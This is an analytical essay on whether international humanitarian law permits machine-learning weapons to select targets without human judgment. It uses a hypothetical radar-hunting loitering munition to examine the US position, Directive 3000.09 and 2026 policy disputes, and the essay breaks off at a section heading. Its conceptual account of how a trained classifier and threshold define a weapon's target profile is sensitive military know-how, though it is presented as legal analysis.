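# Can technical research make machine-learning weapons lawful without human judgment?

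## What the law demands and how a learned weapon selects targets

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once a person has activated it, selects and strikes targets without further human intervention. Armed forces have long used simple versions, such as landmines, which go off when a person or vehicle passes over them, and the guns that warships carry to shoot down incoming missiles. More recently, engineers have begun to train models on data to pick out targets, instead of writing the rules by hand. A weapon built this way, a "learned weapon", raises more sharply than older ones the question of whether international humanitarian law (IHL), the law that governs the conduct of armed conflict, allows a machine to select targets.

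The United States and some other states hold that existing law, sound engineering and testing are enough to govern machine-learning weapons. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), campaign groups and many scholars argue that trained software is opaque, that legal categories depend on context, and that the law requires people to judge. States have debated this since 2013 under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms, mostly in its Group of Governmental Experts (GGE). In 2019 they agreed that international humanitarian law (IHL) applies in full to autonomous weapons, but left open how much human involvement compliance requires. A review conference in November 2026 ended without a mandate to negotiate a treaty, and talks will continue until 2028. Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, reported that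 Russia had blocked formal negotiations, while JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributed the outcome to opposition from both Russia and the United States. For now, the general rules of IHL govern these weapons.

### What counts as an autonomous weapon

States do not all agree on a definition of autonomous weapons (US Congressional Research Service, 2026), but the working definitions are similar. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a position paper first published in October 2025, covers weapons that, once activated, select targets and apply force to them without human intervention. The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, uses almost the same words. It adds that a weapon that can select and engage targets without further input still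 counts as autonomous even if an operator can override it.

Neither definition depends on artificial intelligence. The ICRC counts mines as rudimentary autonomous weapons, although the directive excludes them. Using artificial intelligence in targeting does not always make a weapon autonomous. Software that sifts drone footage and proposes targets to an analyst is a decision-support system, because a person still chooses what to strike, even if that person relies heavily on the proposal. The same trained model could be used in either kind of system, depending on whether its output goes to a person or directly to the weapon. Autonomous navigation, or automatic tracking of a target that a person has already chosen, does not make a weapon autonomous either.

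The directive also defines a "semi-autonomous" weapon as one that engages only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. A particular flotilla of enemy ships counts as a specific group, but a type of target, such as one model of tank, does not. An operator who sets a weapon to find and destroy any tank of that model has therefore activated an autonomous weapon, even if the operator chose the type of target carefully.

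These definitions may soon change. *Defining Autonomy*, from the think tank CSIS, reports that a presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026 ordered the directive to be updated within 90 days and reviewed every year after that. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, written while the update was pending, says that "autonomous weapons" has no settled meaning and that people routinely conflate its sub-categories.

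### From training data to strike

A loitering munition is a small aircraft with a warhead that circles over an area until it finds something to hit. Armed forces already use autonomous weapons against targets that include military radars. The example here is a hypothetical loitering munition built to destroy air-defence radars, with a trained model in place of the usual hand-written list of signals.

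Engineers first collect recordings of radar transmissions, each with its own frequency, pulse length and interval between pulses, and label them by source, such as enemy air-defence radar, friendly radar, airport radar or the navigation set on a fishing boat. They then train a model, typically a deep neural network, which is a long chain of simple calculations containing many adjustable numbers. The model gives each recording a score between 0 and 1. The training software compares the score with the label, adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this until the scores are good enough. *Machine Learning Weapons and International Humanitarian Law* (Hua, 2020) explains that this method appeals to militaries because nobody has to specify by hand which features matter, and the model can draw distinctions that a human trainer could not write down. For the same reason, people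 find it hard to say how the model arrives at its output.

The trained model then supplies the weapon's target profile, the general pattern of sensor data that triggers a strike. In an older weapon, someone writes the profile out, for example as a band of frequencies and a pulse pattern. In the learned version, no one lists the signals that count as targets. The developers set a threshold *τ*, and the profile is the set of all signals *x* for which the model's score *f(x)* is at least *τ*. A higher threshold means fewer strikes on the wrong transmitter but more enemy radars missed, so whoever sets *τ* decides how much risk to bystanders to accept in order to miss fewer radars, perhaps years before any attack.

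A commander then activates the munition by marking out a search area, setting a time limit and launching it. When its sensor picks up a signal that scores above the threshold, the munition dives on the transmitter, provided that the transmitter is inside the search area and the time limit has not passed.

At launch, the commander knows the type of target, the limits of the search, the test results and whatever intelligence there is about the area, but not which radar the munition will hit, exactly when or where, or who will be standing beside it. Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac (2021), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, trace this gap to the fact that the weapon's surroundings partly trigger the strike. People can therefore decide to use force much further ahead than with other weapons, and they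 base that decision on assumptions about what the circumstances will be.

The risk of a false match depends on the size of the area and the length of the flight as well as the quality of the model. Suppose the model wrongly matches one civilian transmitter in a thousand, and 200 of them come within range during a flight. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false match is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 18 per cent. Halving the number of transmitters in range roughly halves the risk, with no change to the software.

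Whether a weapon keeps learning in use makes a considerable legal difference. Hua writes about weapons that do, so the weapon a commander launches may behave differently from the one engineers tested. Developers can instead fix the model after training. A fixed model may still be hard to explain, but its parameters are the same on the battlefield as on the test range, so any change in its performance comes from the conditions in which it is used.

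### The rules

Most of the treaty rules that bear on this munition stand in Additional Protocol I of 1977, which supplements the Geneva Conventions.

Distinction is the duty to attack only combatants and military objectives, never civilians or civilian objects. A person's protection from attack can change within seconds. Civilians who take a direct part in hostilities lose it for as long as they participate, and soldiers gain it if they surrender or their wounds leave them defenceless. An object is a military objective only if it makes an effective contribution to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and if destroying, capturing or neutralizing it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A tank, a warship or a military radar is a military objective by nature. A hotel becomes one by use while troops are sleeping in it, and stops being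 one once they leave and it no longer serves the enemy's military action.

Proportionality bans an attack if the expected harm to civilians and civilian objects would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage that the attacker anticipates. Both are judged by what the attacker could reasonably foresee, not by the attack's actual results. Foreseeable indirect harm counts too, such as the loss of a town's water supply after a strike cuts the power to its pumps. The treaty gives no figure or formula for "excessive".

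The duty to take precautions in attack is more practical. Attackers must do everything feasible to verify that a target is a military objective, choose weapons and methods that minimize civilian harm, and give effective advance warning of attacks that may affect civilians, unless circumstances do not permit it. They must also cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that it would break the rules. "Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances, including military considerations. The Protocol places several of these duties on "those who plan or decide upon an attack", and lawyers dispute how that phrase applies to machines.

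Two further rules concern the weapon itself. IHL bans weapons that are indiscriminate by nature, meaning those that no one can direct at a specific military objective or whose effects no one can limit as the law requires. Article 36 of the Protocol also imposes a duty of legal review, under which a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon must determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances" (ICRC, *Article 36 of Additional Protocol I*). The vast majority of states are party to the Protocol, according to the ICRC's *Legal Review of New Weapons*. However, the ICRC notes in its guide that Article 36 does not specify how a state should carry out the review. Two states could therefore examine the same weapon with very different rigour and both claim to have complied.

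The United States is not a party to the Protocol, but it is still bound by customary law, the rules that grow out of what states consistently do and accept as obligatory. The ICRC's study of custom lists distinction, proportionality, the precautions and the ban on indiscriminate weapons among those rules, and each has a counterpart in the treaty. This is the ICRC's account, however, and a state can accept a rule while contesting its exact content. Custom and the treaty also differ on cases of doubt. The Protocol presumes that a person or object is civilian, whereas the ICRC describes the general duty in less strict terms, as an assessment of whether there are sufficient indications to warrant an attack.

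Article 36 is the least certain of these obligations for a state outside the treaty. *The development of new anti-personnel weapons* (2017) argues that the article only codified the customary duty to carry out one's obligations in good faith. This is somewhat persuasive, since a state that promises not to use unlawful weapons can hardly decline to find out whether its weapons are unlawful. But the duty of good faith does not specify how thorough the inquiry must be. In practice, the United States reviews its weapons under its own policy. Under Directive 3000.09, the Defense Department's General Counsel helps review the legality of autonomous weapons that need senior approval, and everyone who authorizes, directs or operates them must follow the law of war.

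### The weapon and the attack

The law therefore requires two assessments. Reviewers examine the weapon in its normal or expected use, before any particular battle, and commanders judge each attack in its circumstances. A weapon can pass review and still be unlawful to use in a particular attack.

The ICRC gives the example of a weapon set to engage one type of enemy troop carrier. The weapon's design need not be indiscriminate, but a commander who activates it where civilian vehicles could reasonably be expected to trigger a strike launches an indiscriminate attack. The same reasoning applies to the radar munition. Using it over a desert front with no other transmitters nearby may be easy to defend, but using it with the same model near a busy port, where dozens of civilian vessels run similar radars, may not be.

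How strict the first level is depends on interpretation. In the ICRC's view, a weapon must be capable of lawful use in *all* of its normal or expected circumstances. Under a looser reading, any weapon with at least one lawful use would pass. The two readings differ widely for a learned weapon that works well in open country and badly in cities. A state can narrow that difference by defining "normal use" as open country and restricting its forces to using the weapon there.

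At the second level, the duties apply to an "attack", and it is not obvious when an attack by an autonomous weapon starts. The ICRC, which acknowledges that views differ, treats each selection and engagement of a target as a separate attack that begins when a person activates the weapon. On this view, the commander must assess in advance every strike that could occur, across the whole area and period, allowing for all reasonably foreseeable changes. The ICRC thinks commanders can do this only under strict limits on targets, area and duration. If an attack instead started when the sensor found a match, there might be no person in a position to assess anything at that moment.

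Boulanin and colleagues derive a similar structure from a survey of the rules. People must be able to foresee reliably whether the weapon's effects would break the law, and to operate it in a way that respects distinction, proportionality and precautions. Boulanin and colleagues add that it must be possible, after the event, to trace what the weapon did back to the people responsible.

### Predictability, reliability and opacity

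Arguments about learned weapons often treat these three properties as one. They come apart in practice, and different rules bear on each.

Reliability is how consistently a weapon performs as intended, while predictability is how well people can foresee what it will do in given circumstances. A landmine may be highly reliable, going off every time something heavy enough presses on it, yet the person who laid it does not know whether that will be a soldier or a farmer. Similarly, the radar munition's sensor and fuse may never fail, but a commander who does not know what else is transmitting in the area cannot predict what it will hit. A munition can also be unreliable but predictable. If it detonates only nine times in ten, its user may still know quite precisely what it will strike when it works.

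Opacity is the difficulty of saying why a trained model produced a given output. Hua makes a related distinction between unpredictable systems, which are hard to anticipate, and inscrutable ones, which are hard to explain afterwards. A fixed model can be inscrutable and still fairly predictable if engineers have measured how often it errs under conditions like those in which it will be used. Its predictability depends heavily on that similarity, and conditions in war may differ from those in the tests.

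The ICRC links the three properties closely. In its view, using a weapon whose output the user cannot understand, predict or explain is "tantamount to blind firing", and the weapon's opacity can make it indiscriminate by nature. It is most concerned about weapons whose functioning can change after activation. It is less clear whether the same objection applies to a fixed and well-measured model. A user who cannot explain a model's scores may still have good reason to expect it to strike radars and leave fishing boats alone, and the ban on indiscriminate weapons concerns where a weapon can be aimed and whether its effects can be limited. The directive also requires all three properties. Weapons must function as anticipated in realistic conditions, be robust enough to keep failures rare and their consequences small, and use technology that the relevant personnel can audit and explain.

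### Three meanings of "without human judgment"

Human judgment here means a person's assessment of whether an attack is lawful. A person can make that assessment before activating the weapon, while supervising it, or at the time of the strike. "Without human judgment" can therefore mean that no one assesses the attack at any stage, that no one assesses it after activation, or that no one assesses the particular target. The radar munition can fit any of these descriptions, depending on how a force uses it.

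| How the force uses the munition | Does a person assess legality at all? | After activation? | For the particular radar? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An operator selects one located radar and the munition homes in on it | Yes | No | Yes |
| A commander sends it to search an area for a type of radar, with no data link | Yes | No | No |
| The same search, but an operator watches and can call it off | Yes | Yes | Only if there is time to look |
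| A sensor network launches it automatically when a radar switches on | No | No | No |

In the top row, nobody exercises judgment after launch, yet few would call the strike a machine's choice, since a person looked at that radar and decided to destroy it. Under the directive, the munition in this row is semi-autonomous. In the two searches it is autonomous, because "this type of radar" is not a specific target group. An operator who can call off the flight makes the munition "operator-supervised", but it is still autonomous.

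If "without human judgment" means none at any stage, very few people defend the munition. The ICRC insists that a human always makes the decision to launch a weapon, and even in the bottom row of the table, somebody switched on the sensor network. If that counts as the activation, the person who did it, perhaps weeks earlier, still knew almost nothing about the attack that followed and so could hardly have weighed its civilian harm against its military advantage.

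If "without human judgment" means no human judgment after activation, the answer depends on how much can change during the munition's flight. A military radar is a military objective by nature, so its classification is unlikely to change within an hour, but its surroundings may. If the enemy drives a mobile radar from a field into a hospital courtyard, a strike that was proportionate at launch may become unlawful. The duty to cancel an attack when this becomes apparent is of little use if nobody is watching and the munition cannot be recalled. The ICRC concludes that the rules on precautions may require an attacker to use another weapon that allows a person to intervene, where this is feasible and would reduce the harm to civilians. A force that could have fitted a data link would therefore have to explain why it did not.

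In the remaining case, a person has approved the type of target, the area and the time, but no one assesses the individual radar. The munition is easiest to defend here. Air-defence radars are easier to tell from civilian objects than most targets are, and the ICRC accepts that a commander who sends loitering munitions against them as part of a larger air attack may judge the advantage of each strike in light of the whole attack. The ICRC would restrict autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature and to places without civilians, and this munition could meet both limits over an empty desert. So even the ICRC, which wants a new treaty, reads existing law as requiring a person to have judged in advance every strike the munition could make, rather than to look at every radar before it is struck.

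That advance judgment becomes much harder if the search moves to a city, because the commander cannot know which rooftop the radar will be on or how many families live beneath it. Engineers might respond by adding a camera and a second model that estimates how many people are near the target and holds fire above a set number. The legal effect of this addition depends on a disagreement that Boulanin and colleagues identify among states and experts. Some see IHL as concerned only with effects, so that any mix of people and machines is acceptable if the results are lawful. On this view, a second model that worked well enough could make the city search lawful. Others hold that IHL also requires people to make evaluations themselves. On their view, even if the model held fire correctly every time, a person would still not have made the assessment the law requires.

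## The United States' case: existing law, sound engineering and testing

The United States' position does not fully match either side of the disagreement that Boulanin and colleagues describe. It agrees with many of its critics that people, not machines, must make the judgments that IHL requires. But it holds that people can make them before launch, about a type of target in a given area, and then let the weapon find and strike the individual targets. On this account, existing law is sufficient, but commanders also need a weapon that does what they expect, and the United States relies on engineering, testing and training to provide it. It makes most of this argument in two working papers submitted to the GGE in 2017 and 2018.

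### Duties for people, not for weapons

In the 2017 paper, which the Department of Defense keeps on its website, the United States bases its argument on the view that rules such as distinction and proportionality impose duties on states and other parties to a conflict. The paper adds that individuals must ensure compliance according to their roles. Section 6.5.9 of the Defense Department's *Law of War Manual*, a guide for US commanders and military lawyers, likewise states that these rules bind persons and that an inanimate object cannot have obligations.

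The United States therefore holds that a weapon does not have to make legal determinations. Under IHL, people must be able to use a missile in line with the principle of distinction, but the missile itself does not have to determine whether its target is a military objective. Homing missiles have steered themselves onto targets for many years, and no state has had to show that the missiles could assess the legality of a strike.

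This answers a common objection, that no machine can weigh civilian lives against military advantage. The model in the previous section's radar munition cannot judge whether a target is a military objective or whether civilian harm would be excessive. On the US view it does not need to, because the commander makes both judgments, knowing what kind of equipment the munition searches for and what else is likely to be in the search area.

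The commander's legal duties are no lighter when the weapon picks the target. The law forbids using the weapon if a person would expect its use to cause excessive civilian harm. The duty to take feasible precautions also applies and, depending on the circumstances, might include monitoring the weapon and stopping it if it malfunctions or the situation changes. The *Law of War Manual* adds that this duty may be greater for people who use weapons with more sophisticated autonomous functions. The United States treats any ability of the weapon to assess its surroundings, such as a second model that counts the people near a target, as an extra aid to the commander, who remains responsible for complying with the law.

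US legal reviews follow the same reasoning. Reviewers generally ask whether customary law or a treaty binding the United States prohibits a weapon in all circumstances, and they leave most targeting questions to the commanders who will know the facts. To decide whether a weapon is inherently indiscriminate, they ask whether people could use it lawfully "under any set of circumstances and in particular the intended concept of employment". This is more permissive than the ICRC's test of lawful use in all expected circumstances, although the reference to intended employment brings the two tests closer. The radar munition would probably pass because it could be used lawfully on the desert front, and the commander would decide whether to send it to a busy port.

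The United States does recognise one unusual feature of autonomous weapons, which is that developers decide in advance how the weapon will respond to a situation in combat. Some questions about targeting therefore arise during design, and the 2017 paper suggests that lawyers and engineers consider them at that stage. In a learned weapon, the choice of the threshold *τ* is one such question.

### A weapon that does what its commander intends

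If the duties fall on people, much depends on the link between a person's decision and the weapon's behaviour. The United States' *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018) treats this link as the key issue. A commander who intends to attack only lawful targets can comply with the law if the weapon does what the commander intends. The danger is an "unintended engagement", a strike that hits people or objects the operators did not intend to target, or that causes unacceptable collateral damage. Even a strike on an authorised target can be unintended if the facts change significantly before it happens, for instance if the parties negotiate a ceasefire.

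Commanders can sometimes secure the link by simple means. They can confine a weapon to an area that is itself a military objective, such as an enemy headquarters complex, so that using it resembles firing artillery at that area. They can also rely on a signature that civilian objects generally lack, as many states already do with weapons that detect enemy radar emissions. The United States cites the High-speed Anti-Radiation Missile and the SMArt 155 artillery shell, which sense programmed categories of target and guide themselves to them. In its view, the people who fire these weapons choose the category of target and do not delegate a decision to a machine, and the programming carries out their choice better than an unguided shell could.

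These examples support the US case well for weapons whose target profile a person wrote out, but less well for weapons that use a trained model. A person who programs a band of frequencies knows what will trigger the weapon, even without knowing what will be in the area. With a trained model, the commander intends to strike enemy air-defence radars, but the munition strikes whatever scores at or above the threshold *τ*, and people have to test how closely the two match. In 2018 the United States acknowledged part of this problem. It noted that AI systems at the time often used processes that were opaque to their operators, and pointed to research by DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, on models that can explain their rationale.

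Matching a weapon's effects to its operators' intentions is also not enough if those intentions rest on false information. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that early in the war with Iran, US forces mistakenly struck a girls' school that their data labelled as a military facility, reportedly because the data were out of date. Presumably the weapon hit what its operators had aimed at, so better guidance would not have helped, although fresher data or another look at the building might have.

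### What testing contributes

According to the 2017 paper, rigorous testing and sound development are good practices but are "not required by the law of war as such". They give commanders a reasonable expectation of a weapon's likely effects in different settings and reduce the risk of malfunctions that harm civilians. The United States states in the 2018 paper that the commander "must make the legal judgments required by IHL", including those on distinction and proportionality. It does not claim that testing makes a weapon lawful or that engineering can replace human judgment.

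In practice, though, the case depends on testing more than the phrase "good practices" suggests. In the earlier example, an error rate of one in a thousand gave the radar munition an 18 per cent chance of at least one false match per flight. A commander who knows this can weigh it against the value of the radar. If nobody has measured the error rate and it is really one in fifty, the chance is 1 − 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 98 per cent, and the commander's assessment is a guess. A commander who must judge the expected harm therefore seems to need test results or equally good evidence. The United States could accept this without giving up its formal point, because the law would require an informed judgment and testing would be the usual way to inform it.

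Test results are of little use to operators who misunderstand the weapon. The United States draws this lesson from studies of automation accidents, including cases in which Patriot air-defence batteries shot down friendly aircraft. Operators were often at fault, and better training and closer adherence to procedures could have prevented some of their mistakes. The United States therefore emphasises interfaces that trained operators can readily understand, which show the state of the system and provide clear steps for switching functions on and off.

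The United States sees no gap in responsibility when a strike goes wrong. States are responsible for how their armed forces use autonomous weapons, individuals are responsible for their own decisions to use them, and people who commit wrongdoing during development or testing may be liable, at least under domestic law. But the United States also holds that mere accidents and equipment malfunctions do not violate the law of war, even if they kill civilians, and that investigators must judge a commander by the information available at the time. This combination is somewhat uncomfortable for machine-learning weapons, because a commander may rely in good faith on test results that turn out not to fit the battlefield, and civilians may die without anyone having broken the law. The United States could fairly reply that the same is true of an ordinary missile whose guidance fails. But that reply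 makes the quality of testing more important, and on the US reading the law does not directly require any particular standard of testing.

### The humanitarian argument

The United States also argues that autonomy can make war less dangerous for civilians. Some munitions already deactivate or destroy themselves after a set time, so they don't endanger people who pass by later. Guided bombs miss less often than unguided ones. Systems that shoot down incoming rockets and mortar shells give commanders more time to plan a precise response, when they might otherwise fire back at once towards the launch site. A smart grenade launcher that reaches fighters behind cover may remove the need to shell a neighbourhood with artillery. The United States concludes in the 2018 paper that using a technology that better protects civilians is likely to be more ethical than not using it.

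Most of these examples concern weapons that hit a chosen target more accurately or intercept projectiles. They show that automation can reduce civilian harm, but they are weaker evidence about weapons that use a trained model to choose among targets on the ground. Less harm per attack also may not mean less harm over a whole war. The United States itself points out that smart weapons allow attacks in circumstances where cruder ones would cause excessive casualties, so each attack could kill fewer people while the number of attacks rises. Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat from Arizona, made a related point to NOTUS, arguing that taking people out of targeting decisions makes killing, and therefore going to war, easier. Neither side can settle this by argument, because the outcome depends on how armies use the weapons.

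The United States makes the humanitarian argument but adds that states need not necessarily use smart weapons whenever they are available.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The 2023 version of the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 puts much of this argument into practice. Its central requirement is that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The United States calls "appropriate" a flexible term because the right level may differ between weapons, types of warfare and even functions within one weapon. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that the directive requires broad human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon, but not manual control. US policy does not prohibit lethal autonomous weapons.

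The version of the radar munition that searches an area for a type of radar, for example, needs senior approval twice. Before formal development begins, two under secretaries (for policy, and for research and engineering) and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must verify that the design allows for human judgment and accounts for risks to anything that is not a target. The munition must be able to stay within the time and area its commander intends, or else to break off or ask for further input. The officials also check that testing plans are adequate and that lawyers have completed a preliminary review.

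In the review before fielding, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the one for research, and the officials examine results instead of plans. By then, testers must have assessed the munition under realistic conditions, including possible enemy countermeasures, and engineers must have shown that they can reprogram it quickly if it behaves in unintended ways. Operators and commanders need training in its limitations. The legal review must be complete, and there must be a system for detecting changes in the environment, the incoming data or the way units use the munition.

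Some weapons are exempt from the senior review but still need testing and legal review. They include semi-autonomous weapons and certain operator-supervised systems that defend bases, vehicles or ships against sudden attack by engaging materiel, such as incoming missiles. The officials must review a weapon again if a change is substantial enough to fall outside the original approval. Retraining the radar munition's model could be such a change, as could planning to use the munition around ports when it was approved for deserts. Smaller changes still require checks that critical safety features have not deteriorated. A munition that kept learning in flight would be hard to reconcile with these rules, because nobody could test each new state before the next strike.

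These safeguards are fairly demanding on paper and address several problems specific to learned weapons, but the directive sets no maximum error rate. It defines minimizing failures as reducing unintended engagements "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", and leaves officials to set the thresholds. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need, although Congress now requires notice of any waiver. Outsiders can also learn little about how strict the reviews are. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* describes the department as disclosing little about how it applies the directive or which weapons have gone through the process. The department can also rewrite the directive, because it is policy and not a statute.

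### Judgment instead of control

Campaigners and many states want a rule that requires meaningful human control. The United States rejects this. In the 2018 paper, it imagines an operator who controls every aspect of a weapon but reflexively presses a button to approve each strike the system recommends. This operator has control but exercises little or no judgment. People can also sometimes achieve what they want by giving up control. A US Air Force system takes over an aircraft when it detects an imminent collision with the ground, then returns control to the pilot. It has helped to prevent crashes. Automated defences such as the Phalanx gun can hit incoming projectiles faster and more accurately than a human gunner.

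The button example is a good argument against any rule that only requires a person to be present, but it does not show that control is unnecessary. Careful judgment at launch does not help if the enemy then moves the radar next to a hospital and nobody can recall the munition. The US answer is the duty to take feasible precautions, which may require a means of recall in some circumstances but not all.

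The United States also objects that technical progress would soon make any codified standard for human-machine interaction obsolete. It argues that a design that would risk indiscriminate effects today might, with better technology, harm fewer civilians than the alternatives. It therefore recommends that states share their practices and review their own weapons under the general principles of the law of war.

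In 2023, the United States joined Australia, Canada, Japan, Poland, South Korea and the United Kingdom in proposing draft articles on autonomous weapons to the Group of Governmental Experts. The articles restate and apply existing international humanitarian law. They would rule out, for example, weapons designed to attack civilians and weapons designed for engagements for which no human command would be responsible. People would also have to be able to anticipate and control a weapon's effects as far as distinction and proportionality require. "Control" here refers to the effects of an attack, as in the existing ban on indiscriminate weapons, and not to an operator's control over the weapon.

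When the GGE discussed its draft text in March 2026, the United States again rejected the term "human control" and favoured "good faith human judgement and care". Control is partly a property of the weapon, so a munition that nobody can recall might fail the test however conscientious its user. Good faith and care describe a person's conduct, so a commander who studied the test results, limited the search area and launched the same munition could satisfy that standard. The wording also fits the US account of responsibility, in which the question after a failed attack is whether the commander acted reasonably and in good faith on the information available.

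Russia also holds that existing law is sufficient. In its papers for the GGE, it has accepted that people should keep control over autonomous weapons but insisted that each state decide what form that control takes. It regards "meaningful human control" as a political notion with no basis in law and, like the United States, has argued that highly automated weapons could reduce mistaken strikes on civilians. Russia's position is harder to test than the American one, because a state that sets its own standard of control and judges its own compliance gives others very little to examine. The US procedure also relies on self-assessment, but outsiders can at least ask whether the Pentagon has followed its published criteria.

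### The rules under revision in 2026

In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a new policy requiring vendors to let the military deploy their AI models for "any lawful use". The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) says the order implies that the department would reassess its earlier restraints. If lawfulness is the only limit on how the military uses a vendor's model, it matters much more what the law requires of an autonomous weapon.

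Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, refused. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), the company was reportedly willing to adapt its usage policies for the Pentagon but would not allow mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in a company statement that such weapons "may prove critical for our national defense", but that today's frontier AI systems "are simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons". On February 27 President Donald Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth then directed the department to designate the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic went to court in March, and a district court granted a preliminary injunction on March 26. On April 8 an appeals court denied the company's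 motion for a stay, and the Congressional Research Service says this undid the injunction.

Amodei's objection to autonomous weapons fits within the US framework. Amodei argued that the technology does not yet perform well enough, not that IHL requires a person to approve each target, and Directive 3000.09 assigns such questions of performance to testers and senior officials. Part of the dispute was therefore about whether the supplier or the military should judge the technology's performance. The objection also concerns large general-purpose models, and does not show that a small model trained only to recognise radar signals is equally unreliable. As of April there was no public evidence that the Pentagon was using Claude or any other frontier model inside an autonomous weapon. In May, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), the Pentagon announced agreements with eight leading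 AI companies to deploy their technology on its classified networks.

On June 5, Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), the source of the 90-day order to update Directive 3000.09. The update must fit the memorandum's general policy. Agencies are to accelerate adoption by "eliminating unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", but they must also ensure that AI systems are reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and that commanders remain accountable for respecting civil liberties and the law. The memorandum defines robustness to include performance outside intended operating conditions, which is difficult for a trained model to achieve. It does not mention "appropriate levels of human judgment", so it is unclear whether the updated directive will keep that phrase.

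The deadline fell on September 3, 2026. By early December no public report of a new text had appeared, so it is unclear what, if anything, the Pentagon has changed. It may still have met the deadline, because the secretary must notify the congressional defense committees within 30 days of any change but could do so before the public sees the text. Meanwhile the Pentagon is expanding its use of unmanned systems. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported on December 2 that a planned command for these systems should reach its initial operational capability by October 2027.

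Analysts want different things from the rewrite. CSIS wants the definition of an autonomous weapon to cover the software that combines sensor feeds and selects targets, even when a separate drone or missile delivers the force. This could extend the directive to some decision-support software that it does not now cover. Just Security argues for updating the existing definitions rather than replacing them entirely.

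In a letter to Hegseth on June 12, Gallego (2026) raised concerns about the speed of the exercise and warned that weaker safeguards or rushed reviews could lead to friendly fire and civilian casualties, including in countries that host US forces. Those countries might then withdraw access to bases or airspace, which would give adversaries a reason to provoke such incidents by manipulating hastily fielded weapons. Gallego's questions included how the new text would prevent friendly fire and whether the Pentagon had assigned staff to civilian harm. The argument rests on military interest as much as on law, so it may carry more weight in the Pentagon.

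The senator had received no answer when NOTUS reported on the letter the following week, before its June 26 deadline. A Defense Department official did tell the outlet that, under the directive, "a human operator has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities". That is consistent with the directive if it means that a person decides to deploy the weapon, but it is wrong in the usual sense, in which a person selects each target or specific group of targets. The Congressional Research Service states that the requirement of human judgment does not mean a human in the loop, and the directive has an approval process for weapons that operate without one.

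The Senate Armed Services Committee would put some of these safeguards into law. Its draft of the annual defense bill, finished on June 10, urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomy and military AI, but also requires appropriate human judgment and includes the directive's review process. According to the Arms Control Association, the draft would also require the Pentagon to keep records of target selection and a repository of failures and near misses. It would give a central role to the department's operational test office, although the Pentagon has proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official who worked on the 2023 revision, was not greatly worried about the rewrite because he trusted the military to value reliable weapons. But he told NOTUS that Congress could usefully write into law that people are central to decisions to use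 force.

If Congress adopted the draft, the Pentagon could no longer drop the requirement of human judgment by revising its own policy. The draft would also go further than the directive by requiring that weapons allow human operators to supervise them, include some method of intervention or termination, and have fail-safes that enable manual control. Read literally, this would exclude the radar munition that searches without a data link, a weapon that officials can approve under the 2023 directive.

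## The scholars' case that the law asks for a result, not a human

Under the US position, the commander makes the legal judgments and the weapon carries them out. Some legal scholars go further and argue that IHL sets a standard for how attacks must turn out. In their view, a weapon meets that standard if it distinguishes targets and limits civilian harm as well as a reasonable attacker would, whoever or whatever selected the targets. In its strongest form, this argument means that a very low error rate could relieve the commander of the duty to weigh the attack, which the US position does not allow.

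Most of the legal groundwork comes from *Out of the Loop* (Schmitt and Thurnher, 2013), a response by two US Naval War College professors to Human Rights Watch's call for a ban on autonomous weapons. Their position is more cautious than the view they helped inspire, and it leaves a good deal to people.

### Why autonomy alone does not make a weapon unlawful

Schmitt and Thurnher begin with the rules that can make a weapon unlawful in itself. The ban on weapons that cause unnecessary suffering concerns the injury, not how the weapon selects its victim. The ban on weapons that are indiscriminate by nature covers those with uncontrollable effects, such as the spread of a contagious disease, but the problem there is what the weapon delivers. It also covers weapons that no one can aim, and this is the only part of these rules that could apply to a weapon because of how it selects targets.

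Their example is the Scud missile, which Iraq fired during the 1990–91 Gulf War. It was too inaccurate to use lawfully against cities, but an army could lawfully fire it at troops in open desert. By the same reasoning, an autonomous weapon that cannot tell combatants from civilians at all could lawfully attack a tank formation in a remote desert, as long as its users can keep it there. But an anti-personnel weapon designed for cities would be indiscriminate by nature unless it could tell combatants from civilians.

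This is a good answer to the claim that IHL already bans all autonomous weapons. But it does not show that a machine can replace human judgment, because the desert attack is lawful only if somebody has established that there are no civilians in the area.

Schmitt and Thurnher also insist that the law cannot require more of autonomous weapons than of weapons that people operate. Fighters have disguised themselves as civilians for centuries, yet lawyers have not concluded that a weapon is indiscriminate just because its operator might be fooled. The later argument from equal performance comes from this principle.

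### Doubt, proportionality and thresholds set in advance

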